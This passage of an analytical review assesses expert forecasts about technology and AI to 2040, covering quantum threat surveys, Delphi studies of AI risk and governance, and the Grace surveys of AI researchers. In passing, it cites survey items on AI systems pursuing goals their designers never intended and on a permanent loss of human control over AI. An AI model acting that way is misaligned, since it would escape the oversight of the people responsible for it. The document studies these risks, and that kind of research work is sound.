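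Quantum computing is the easiest case because another group already asks about it precisely. Each year, Canada's Global Risk Institute asks quantum specialists how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption method, within 24 hours. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, which covers the year Weir's team was circulating its statements, gives an average chance of about 33% within 15 years, even on a pessimistic reading of the specialists' answers. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani give an average of between 51% and 70% for the next 15 years, to about 2040. These averages depend on how the researchers convert the answers into numbers, because respondents choose from broad ranges, such as 30% to 70%.

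That survey asks a question that will have an answer, but its respondents fell from 37 in 2023 to 26 in 2025. Ivezic (2026), a security consultant, warns in a commentary on the survey that two or three people changing category could noticeably move the averages.

Even if such a machine exists by 2040, a judge would have to decide whether its effects exceed "limited impact". It may do little damage if most organisations have changed their encryption by then. But quantum computing has already had large effects without it. The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI and quantum computers* (2026) reports that 73% of human traffic on the network of Cloudflare, a large internet company, already uses encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A consultant quoted there estimates that the full transition could cost an organisation between 2.5% and 5% of a year's IT budget,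 spread over several years. A judge who counts that spending could reject the panel's forecast today, while one who counts only useful work by quantum computers might accept it in 2040. A scoreable version would name the effect, such as breaking RSA-2048 or a given annual revenue from quantum computing services.

The token forecast needs more precise terms than "public web assets" and "widely". People already traded Bitcoin when the panel met, so the forecast could be read as true from the start. Weir and colleagues mention stakes in companies as something people might trade, which suggests a stricter test. EconoTimes' *Tokenized Stock Products Reach $4.67 Billion but Remain a Sliver* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026, blockchain products tied to shares and exchange-traded funds were worth about 0.0038% of the markets they track. A stricter forecast could be that this share will reach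 1% by the end of 2040. It would have to grow about 263-fold, or by nearly 50% a year for 14 years. That is fast, but the number of such products worth more than $1 million rose from three to 348 in less than two years.

The AI safety forecast is nearly impossible to score in its original form, because a critic of the industry could have declared it true on the day of publication and a company could still deny it in 2040. The version about disasters is better, and could read: "By 31 December 2040, a single incident will have killed at least 10,000 people, and an official inquiry will have found that a main cause was an AI system whose developer had skipped standard safety tests." The requirement about tests matters because a disaster could also happen to a careful developer. However, if another of the forecasts comes true and investigators can no longer distinguish accidents from attacks,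 an inquiry may never establish the cause, and the disaster would not count.

The forecasts about truth and attacks both predict that something will become harder, so without an earlier measurement for comparison, judges in 2040 would have to rely on memory. For truth, researchers could have shown a sample of adults a mixture of real and AI-made videos in 2023, recorded the share they classified correctly, and planned to repeat the test in 2040 with new videos. The forecast could then be that this share will fall by at least ten percentage points. This test would measure how well people spot fakes by eye, which is narrower than knowing what is true, because people might learn to rely on trusted publishers instead. For attacks, regulators could record the share of major outages that investigators still cannot classify as accidental or deliberate after a year.

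### The precedent of Kahn and Wiener

Weir and colleagues defend the use of forecasting by citing a review of the 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener forecast in 1967. Judges rated 81% of the forecasts about computers and communications as fulfilled by 2000, compared with between 40% and 50% for defence, materials, biotechnology and the environment, and only 18% for aerospace. Weir and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to use forecasting methods to guide strategy on digital technology.

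The figure comes from *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) and fairly summarizes the judges' decisions. Eight judges scored each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (a bewildering failure), and an average of 2 or lower counted as accurate. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, later reviewed the same list and found that 49% of the forecasts had clearly come true by 2000 and another 25% had come close. His overall result is near that of Albright's judges, so the low total was probably not just due to harsh judging.

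But the precedent offers little support for a Delphi study, because Kahn and Wiener did not run one. By Weir and colleagues' own account, Kahn and Wiener studied long-term historical patterns, listed possible outcomes and discarded incompatible combinations. They also used the same approach in every field, so if it produced 81% in computing and 18% in aerospace, the difference must come mostly from the subjects and the particular forecasts, not the method.

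Albright's explanation is that computers and communications equipment were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967 and continued to do so. Kay (1998) similarly argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone who projected past progress forward from 1966 would have expected too much in almost every area except electronics. This account fits the computing and communications forecasts that Albright's judges rated best, including the pervasive use of computers in business and cheap, high-capacity communication, both of which could follow from falling costs.

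Most of the forecasts for 2040 are about how institutions will behave. They include whether states will encourage developers to skip safety tests, whether courts will recognise tokens as proof of ownership, and whether rival companies will share evidence after a failure, all of which depend on politics, law and commercial interests. Cheaper computing may make fake videos more common, but it does not determine whether people will find ways to check them. A success rate for forecasts about better and cheaper machines is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of these forecasts.

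Kahn and Wiener were also too confident. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Open Philanthropy's review of their record, Muehlhauser (2016) points out that they expected to agree with about 90% to 95% of the optimistic opinions behind their list. Although this could mean only that they gave most items a good chance, they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Those odds, from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought the main 100 more than 83% likely. About 45% of the main 100 came true. Even in computing and communications, their best field, 81% came true, slightly below the confidence they had expressed.

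Other evidence is more favorable to Weir and colleagues. Fye (2013) compared technology forecasts from many sources and found that those about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though the data could not explain why. Expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, but quantitative methods predicted timing better. This supports asking experts which developments to prepare for, but gives less reason to rely on them for what will happen by a fixed date such as 2040.

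Individual futurists have a much less encouraging record, at least when their predictions are marked strictly. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu judged 7% of a list of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil to be correct, though others had reported 86% accuracy for the same list. Luu also found that the more accurate forecasters tended to know their subject deeply, but he had picked several of them from memory because he already thought their records were good. Weir's panel had deep knowledge of smart grids, retail and commercial software, but not obviously of quantum computing.

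Albright's advice to follow sustained trends would also have been easiest to apply to quantum computing. Ivezic reports that estimates of the number of physical qubits, the basic components of a quantum computer, needed to break RSA-2048 fell from 20 million in 2019 to under one million in May 2025. A panel could track that number against the size of the machines companies have built and revise its 2040 forecast as the gap narrows.

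## Recent Delphi studies of AI risk, skills and governance

Most recent Delphi studies of AI cover one field of work, such as pathology, higher education or car manufacturing. Alon, Haidar and colleagues reviewed 13 Delphi studies of AI's future in *The future of artificial intelligence* (2025). Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues cite that review in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) as evidence that very few Delphi studies, if any, had covered AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company practices that control the technology. They therefore asked 29 European experts which AI policies were likely and which were desirable.

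Two other teams looked at AI as a whole. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk might do by late 2030. In *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a study for the UK government, Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth (2026) of the polling company Ipsos asked specialists what people in the UK would need to know about AI over the next ten years.

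| | AI risks | AI skills in the UK | European AI policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel | 272 people in 37 countries | 22 interviewees, 18 survey respondents | 29 people, of whom 12 answered both rounds |
| Dates | September to November 2025 | February to May 2024 | April to June 2024 |
| Stages | Three rounds of ratings | Interviews, then one survey | Two rounds with different questions |
| Time frame | Five years | Ten years | From "the next few years" to two decades |
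| Main answers | Chances of five levels of harm | Likelihood and urgency of each issue | Probability, desirability and importance, from 1 to 5 |

All three teams call their work a Delphi study, but only Saeri's panellists had the chance to revise their ratings.

### Who answered, and how often

Saeri and colleagues accepted anyone with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They invited 826 people from their own database or on a participant's recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. As in Japan's surveys, many respondents selected themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that their panel may be more concerned about AI than experts in general.

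Panellists gave detailed ratings only for risks they said they knew about, so the number rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions are hard to explain. Some people presumably specialise in a risk because they think it is serious, which would push the ratings up, perhaps more for some risks than for others. Because each of the 24 averages comes from a different but overlapping group, small differences between the averages mean little.

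After each of the first two rounds, the researchers showed the panel the anonymous comments and histograms of the ratings, with summaries above them, at least some of which an AI system had written. They also pre-filled each person's earlier answers. This saved a lot of work for people rating a dozen risks, but it makes an unchanged answer hard to interpret, because the person may have weighed the opposing arguments or just clicked past the page.

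Of the panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues give no figures for how far the ratings moved between rounds, so readers can't tell what the later rounds added. The researchers have put their data online, which may allow others to work it out. At the end, the panel still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no track record, such as AI systems that pursue goals their designers never intended.

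The other two studies could not have measured whether experts changed their views between rounds. Ipsos interviewed 22 specialists from technology companies, banks, trade unions, universities and elsewhere for an hour each. Its researchers drew up a list of issues from the interviews, and 18 experts then rated each issue once, much as in the twelve-person study of computing in 2040. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people, of whom 22 replied in the first round and 19 in the second, seven of them for the first time. The researchers wrote new questions for the second round and mentioned the first results only in general terms, because they wanted a wide range of policy ideas more than a settled group view.

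The studies also use the word "consensus" differently. For ratings from 1 to 5, Saeri and colleagues required 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it. Their supplement puts the second figure at 50%, so readers can't tell whether a group in which 55% chose the median counted as reaching consensus. They set no threshold for the severity of the risks, for which panellists gave probabilities. Ojanen and colleagues added up the shares of two neighbouring answers and called 60% low consensus, 70% medium and 80% high. By that rule the panel reached "high" consensus on whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models in the next few years, because 41% answered "unlikely" and 41% answered "neutral". Clemence and colleagues write of "clear consensus" on some points without giving a threshold.

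### The chance of a catastrophe by 2030

For each risk, Saeri's panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something the researchers considered comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

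Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for every risk. These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Chance with mitigations |
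| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

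The ranking of the five matters very little because their average severity ratings differ by at most 0.05 on a five-point scale. The confidence intervals show roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but the whole panel could be wrong by more than that.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent, because the risks are probably correlated. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks also overlap. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, the resulting deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

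The panellists may often have had financial losses in mind when they considered "catastrophic" harm, although many readers will picture a million deaths. One panellist doubted that pragmatic measures could keep losses from discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. Losses at that rate would reach the $100 billion threshold for catastrophe in five years, without any single catastrophic event. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial with six experts but left the upper limit of the "severe" level at $10 billion.

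Another panellist asked what the harm should be compared with. Some formulas for estimating kidney function, for example, work worse for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. Resolution criteria would have settled whether to count all the resulting deaths or only those beyond what would happen with the test doctors would otherwise use.

Governments will probably do more than they do under business as usual, but perhaps not what a given panellist understood by "pragmatic". The researchers deliberately kept that description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would influence the answers. Two scenarios are still more useful to a policymaker than one. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that show how an outcome changes with people's choices, since no one can tell from a probability alone which action would reduce it. But in this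 study, the fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is the average effect of many different policy packages that the panellists imagined.

These figures are also a poor guide to what AI will be able to do. Suppose one panellist is 90% sure that AI systems able to design new weapons will exist by 2030, and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% if they do. Another gives such systems only a 30% chance of existing, but thinks a catastrophe 60% likely if they appear. Both would report an 18% chance of catastrophe, though they disagree widely about whether the technology will exist. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement among AI forecasts to some people forecasting a technical ability, others its everyday use, and others its effect on society.

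The most direct capability forecasts in Saeri's study are in the written comments. One panellist expected that by 2030 the most advanced models could complete 40- to 80-hour engineering tasks on their own. That forecast is testable, but the researchers did not ask the rest of the panel about it. Asking several such questions alongside the harm ratings would have shown which panellists feared more capable AI and which feared weaker safeguards.

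The panel's knowledge of AI risks doesn't make its probabilities reliable either. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over people with a record of accurate forecasting because they thought generalists could not tell 24 technical risks apart. They note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They also chose a forecast period of five years, which ends ten years before 2040, because 10 or 15 years would have added uncertainty without making the results much more useful.

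### Skills forecasts and the cost of delay

The Ipsos experts looked further ahead, to 2034, and focused mostly on how people would adapt to AI. Most expected the British public to understand it much better by then, because people would encounter it at work and at school. Others were unsure, since people need to know less about how tools work as they become easier to use. The experts also disagreed about how soon schools would teach a basic understanding of AI, and some guessed that it could take more than ten years.

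The experts expected AI to widen the gap between people with and without digital skills, although one pointed out that free tools could work like a public library. They clearly agreed that the skills needed by people who build AI would change greatly. For everyone else, they thought that AI would automate some tasks rather than whole jobs, and that office workers would notice more change than manual workers. They disagreed on whether technical skills would become less important than skills such as critical thinking.

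These forecasts all depend on what AI will be able to do, which the published questions did not cover. The forecast about tasks and jobs, for example, covered current and near-future technology. It would fail if AI systems became able to do an entire office job, but Clemence and colleagues don't report how likely the experts thought that was by 2034. The experts could have given very different answers about skills if they had been told to assume such systems would exist.

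Ipsos carried out the survey in April and May 2024 and finished its work on the project in March 2025. The government published the report on 28 January 2026, when some 20 months of the ten-year period had already passed. One interviewee had said that people could often still spot AI-generated content but that this would change "within a year, or less", a deadline that had passed by the time the report was published.

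Another expert said that prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for AI systems, had appeared 18 months earlier and was already fading as the systems improved. The delay before publication was longer than those 18 months. Clemence and colleagues thought that office workers would increasingly need to write good prompts, which may well be true even if the specialist job disappears. But a college planning courses in 2026 would want to know what experts thought after using the newer systems.

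Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments will be too slow if AI systems that could transform society appear in the late 2020s. The delay probably harmed the government less than it harmed outsiders, because the findings had already influenced later parts of the same research project. Some of the advice will also stay useful for longer, since older people and those outside the labour market will still need help with basic digital skills whichever AI system is current. Forecasts about particular tools and jobs lost the most value, and these are the forecasts employers and colleges most need early.

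### Likely policies and desirable ones

The information scientist Murray Turoff described the policy Delphi in 1970. It is meant for questions such as whether a law should pass, which a panel cannot get right or wrong in the same way as a forecast of when the law will pass. According to *The art in policy Delphi practice*, a review of more than 100 such exercises, its purpose was to bring the ideas of different stakeholder groups into studies of the future. A policy Delphi maps disagreement and the assumptions behind it, so it can succeed even if the panel ends up divided.

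Ojanen and colleagues asked for a probability and a desirability score separately. These are some of the average scores from the first round, where 3 is neutral.

| Statement | Probability | Desirability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over the next ten years, AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| The European AI Office will become a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |
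| Robust global AI governance will exist by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU will set up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| EU rules will hinder innovation and drive companies elsewhere | 2.64 | 1.86 |

The researchers call the difference between the two columns a desirability-probability gap. They conclude that the panel saw citizen participation and global governance as highly desirable but "most improbable". The ratings support "highly desirable" but not "most improbable". Both proposals scored just under 3 for probability, with a median of exactly 3, and the panel thought severe restrictions on AI models less likely than either. The experts were unsure whether global governance would happen. One column also cannot be subtracted from the other,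 because a 4 for "likely" and a 4 for "desirable" measure different things.

The statement about governments failing to keep up comes closest to a forecast of AI progress, and 81% of the panel thought it likely or very likely. But panelists could have agreed because they expected AI to advance quickly or because they expected legislation to take years. When asked about the next two decades, a period that runs past 2040, 36% expected AI's effect on society to be "transformative", the highest point on the scale, and 18% expected its risks to be "extreme". These answers don't show which AI abilities the experts had in mind.

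Priorities can depend on the form of the question. The panel gave citizen participation a high score for desirability, but it came last when the experts had to rank five aspects of AI governance. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that experts prefer technical measures when forced to choose, but the average ranks ran only from 2.81 to 3.14, and random ranking would have given each aspect an average of about 3. The panel as a whole therefore had hardly any order of priority, and several members said the ranking questions were difficult to answer.

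The researchers looked for the issues on which experts disagreed most, but found more agreement than they expected. One of the widest splits was over a new international scientific body for AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel or the physics laboratory CERN. Experts rated its importance from 1 to 5, and the interquartile range of their scores was three points. They were also divided over whether the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI, with 58% in favour, 21% against and the rest neutral.

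Some of the agreement probably came from the choice of panel. In the second round, 80% rejected continued reliance on self-regulation by the AI industry, but only one of the 19 respondents worked in industry. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may have produced more faith in formal regulation. *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023), an earlier three-stage Delphi, found no clear consensus among experts. Ojanen and colleagues report that formal regulation and citizens' juries were among the least popular measures in that study, whereas their own panel favoured both enforceable rules and citizen participation.

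Saeri's panel also made judgements of this kind, rating AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and the developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues point out that disagreement about vulnerability is largely factual, so better evidence could reduce it, while disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. Panellists could therefore agree on every forecast for 2030 and still want different laws. For example, one panellist argued that holding AI developers responsible for discrimination would be like blaming knife makers for stabbings. Another compared developers to social media platforms, arguing that platforms should bear most of the blame for misinformation even though individuals share it.

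## One-round surveys of AI researchers and other experts

None of these studies asked its whole panel when AI systems would acquire particular abilities. The main source of such forecasts is a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Her team surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* covers the first survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published as a preprint in January 2024 and as a journal article in October 2025, covers the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

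### The sample and the questions

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked for everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They emailed 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15% of those reached) answered at least one question. A trial on about 2,000 of the researchers had shown that offering $50 brought in more responses, so the team offered it to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, because mentioning risk might have attracted people with strong views about it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods compares it with a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53% larger but had a response rate of 4%.

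The respondents know AI research, but only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something like it would arrive, and the whole questionnaire took about 16 minutes.

Each person saw a random part of the questionnaire. Those who received the section on tasks estimated when AI would be able to do four of the 39 tasks, which gave about 250 answers per task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The team also collected 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were randomly assigned to different versions of a question, so large differences between the groups almost certainly come from the questions rather than the people.

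### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent supplied three points, each giving a probability of HLMI within some number of years. Among people who named years, the median answers were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers first removed impossible answers, such as a probability that fell over time. They also corrected obvious slips, such as "2033" where the question asked for a number of years.

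They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using the gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times. Its form depends on two numbers, called the shape and the scale. In the example, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years give a 10% chance at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50. The last figure is slightly off because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through all three points.

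Some of the fits were much worse. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the answers and found that one respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Replacing the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points hardly changed the group's forecast.

Finally, the researchers averaged everyone's probabilities year by year. If three people give probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95% by 2047, the average is 50%, and 2047 is the group's 50% date. Averaging the years instead wouldn't have made sense, because the researchers recorded an answer of "never" as 100 million years. Among people who named a year for a 50% chance of full automation of labour, the mean answer was about 784,000 years away and the median was 70.

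The group's forecast would also have been different if the researchers had used the median probability for each year instead of the mean. Suppose three people put the chance of full automation by 2040 at 0%, 2% and 70%. The mean is 24% and the median is 2%. Adamczewski found this pattern in the real answers for 2040, with a large majority close to zero and a few far higher. For 2080, the answers formed two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, so an average close to 50% describes almost nobody's opinion.

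### The dates for human-level AI

The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, assuming science continues without major disruption. That date is within the range that *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported from surveys done a decade earlier. The surveys in between gave later dates.

| Survey | Year of survey | 50% chance by |
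| --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040 to 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2047 |

The surveys differ in whom they asked and how they defined the milestone, so a difference of a few years between two teams' results means little. Grace's three surveys used nearly the same questions, which makes the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 more informative. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. The team also widened its pool from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the original two gave almost the same HLMI date as the rest.

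The forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Many of these tasks were expected within a few years, so their forecasts had little room to move. But respondents expected it to take about 22 years for AI to routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and among those who named years, that forecast did not change, give or take about seven years. The researchers may have revised their general impression of AI more than their view of what any given system would soon be able to do.

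A single 50% date also doesn't show how unsure respondents were. In the 2023 survey, they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. In the 2016 survey, that date was 2025, so the 10% date moved two years later even though the 50% date moved earlier.

Grace's team ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts said the results were coming soon, but it had posted nothing newer on its blog by May 2026. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, so the best-known forecasts from AI researchers are three years old.

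### Why tasks and occupations lie 69 years apart

The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116, which is 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey but 69 years later than the date for HLMI. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI) can presumably do every job. The date for full automation of labour should then be no later than the date for HLMI, but in all three published surveys it was more than 60 years later.

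The gap is already there in the median answers, before any fitting or averaging.

| Question | Tasks (HLMI) | Occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a summary on the group's website, reports that some participants were asked about tasks and others about occupations. The inconsistency is therefore between different people's answers, and no participant had a chance to notice it.

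Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they note several differences between the questions. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents had to say when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated and estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. The jobs respondents named most often were in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced especially quickly.

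Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only for the HLMI question. People who expected a long war or a ban on AI research might therefore have given later dates for occupations. But this seems unlikely to explain most of the 69-year gap unless a large share of respondents thought such a disruption likely.

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggested that respondents may have thought the question about occupations was about companies actually replacing their staff, even though the instructions were to consider only what was feasible. That explanation is plausible, because careful readers have made the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

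The forecasts for single occupations were also inconsistent with the HLMI date. The survey's 50% dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers both came after 2047, so the group expected machines to do every human task before they could do either of these jobs. Probably few respondents would have defended that position if asked about it.

Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one also gave the date for occupations. He therefore proposed a single forecast that pools the answers to both questions with equal weight and takes the median probability for each year.

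| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's recalculation gives 2110 for occupations, compared with 2116 from Grace's team. Pooling makes it harder to pick whichever date suits an argument. But the pooled date of 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that should agree and don't, so there is no particular reason to believe it. The pooled 80% date is also earlier than both of the separate ones because of the switch from the mean to the median. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and he advises against reporting the 50% date alone.

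His figures for the spread of opinion are more useful. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. Much of that range comes from the wording of the questions, so it overstates how much the researchers disagree.

### Years, chances and odds

In all of Grace's published surveys, people asked for the chance by a set year also forecast later dates than people asked to name a year, as with the doubled wait for HLMI. For shop assistants, half of the people given the year 2043 put the chance of automation by then at 50% or less. Among those asked when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

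The two effects of wording add up. Respondents asked when HLMI would become 90% likely typically said in 50 years, or about 2073. Those asked for the chance that all occupations would be automatable within 50 years typically said 10%. The same survey can therefore be cited for a 90% or a 10% chance by about 2073, depending on which question is quoted.

In a third approach, Grace's team asked only about the past. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. Projecting each person's rate forward gave a median of 19 years, or about 2042. Most respondents thought that progress had sped up during their careers, so assuming a steady rate should put the date too late. But the date could also be too early for AI that can do every task, because a single area such as speech recognition could reach human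 level long before then. The result is close to the HLMI forecast but does not support the forecast for occupations.

For very small chances, the choice between percentages and odds may matter much more. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that threatens humanity's existence. One group first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. Because that group received both the examples and the new format, the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

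Grace's respondents answered in percentages. Their median chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact question. AI Impacts doubts that they meant something millions of times smaller. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave somewhat higher figures than the rest. If the percentage format were the problem, practice with small probabilities should have lowered their figures.

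These arguments are reasonable, but they can't replace the experiment. The test involved members of the public, and AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them could be much smaller. A future survey could easily settle this by giving the "1 in X" version to a random half of its respondents. The answer would matter most for estimates of rare disasters, including those of the 272 risk experts, who also worked in percentages. It would matter much less for capability milestones, because "50%" and "1 in 2" are equally easy to picture.

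### The software milestones in 2026

The 2023 survey's task forecasts are precise enough to compare roughly with events. All but six of the 39 tasks had a 50% date within ten years. The dates below for the slower tasks were calculated by adding the number of years given in the preprint to 2023.

| Task, without further human input | 50% chance by | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build a website that handles payments | 2028 | Feasible |
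| Download and fine-tune an open language model | 2028 | Feasible |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used open-source software | 2033 | Feasible since 2025 |
| Replicate a machine learning study | 2035 | Probably feasible for many studies |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 2042 | Debatable |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2045 | Debatable |

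The payment site is the best-known of these milestones. Under the full description, an AI system must build a site from scratch to a set of specifications, including the part that customers see, the part that runs on the server and secure payment integration. By late 2026 leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A small shop's site that connects to a payment company's ready-made service is well within that range. A judge who wanted the system to write its own card-processing software might hesitate, but the word "integration" suggests that the survey didn't require this. The forecast was slightly late, or about right allowing for the wide spread around the 50% date.

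Security work progressed faster, although the researchers had expected the flaw-patching task to come last among those they forecast within ten years. In August 2025, automated systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and produced patches for 11 of them.

Even a milestone with detailed wording, such as the one on publishable theorems, can be hard to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, revisits the blogger's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months, after AI systems proved dozens of specialised theorems, the blogger decided that the prediction had failed, but then found on checking that the case was more ambiguous. The survey's milestone is stricter than that prediction, because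 it requires the system to work routinely and on its own, and to think of the theorems as well as prove them.

Writing a machine learning paper raises a similar difficulty. In 2025 a paper produced by a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, 17 years before the date forecast for a paper of full conference quality. But workshops have lower standards than the main programme. One acceptance is also weak evidence because reviewers often disagree, so a fair test would need many submissions.

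An event that arrives early does not by itself discredit a forecast. Each of the group's curves allowed some chance of an early result, and a few surprises are likely among 39 tasks. Tasks that depend on the same advances also tend to arrive early together, so their errors are not fully independent.

The forecasts from the 2016 survey held up fairly well. Levermore (2023) judged that the experts had expected nine of the survey's tasks to be achieved by early 2023 and that ten had been. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which worsened to 0.26 when Levermore made the expected times 1.5 times later and to 0.29 when they were made 1.5 times sooner. So the experts seem to have had the pace about right, although 0.21 is only modestly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. One person made all the judgements, using only public information.

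By 2023 some of the tasks in the survey were out of date. The team had kept every task from 2016, whether or not AI could already do it, to compare the answers over time. One task was to write simple Python code for sorting a list, which ChatGPT could already do. People answer in years from now and the curves start at zero, so the method can't place a milestone in the past. The 50% dates for the easiest tasks fell after the survey even if AI could already do them. Asking first whether AI could already do the task would have fixed this, and also shown how closely the respondents followed work outside their own area.

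### Elon University's written opinions about 2040

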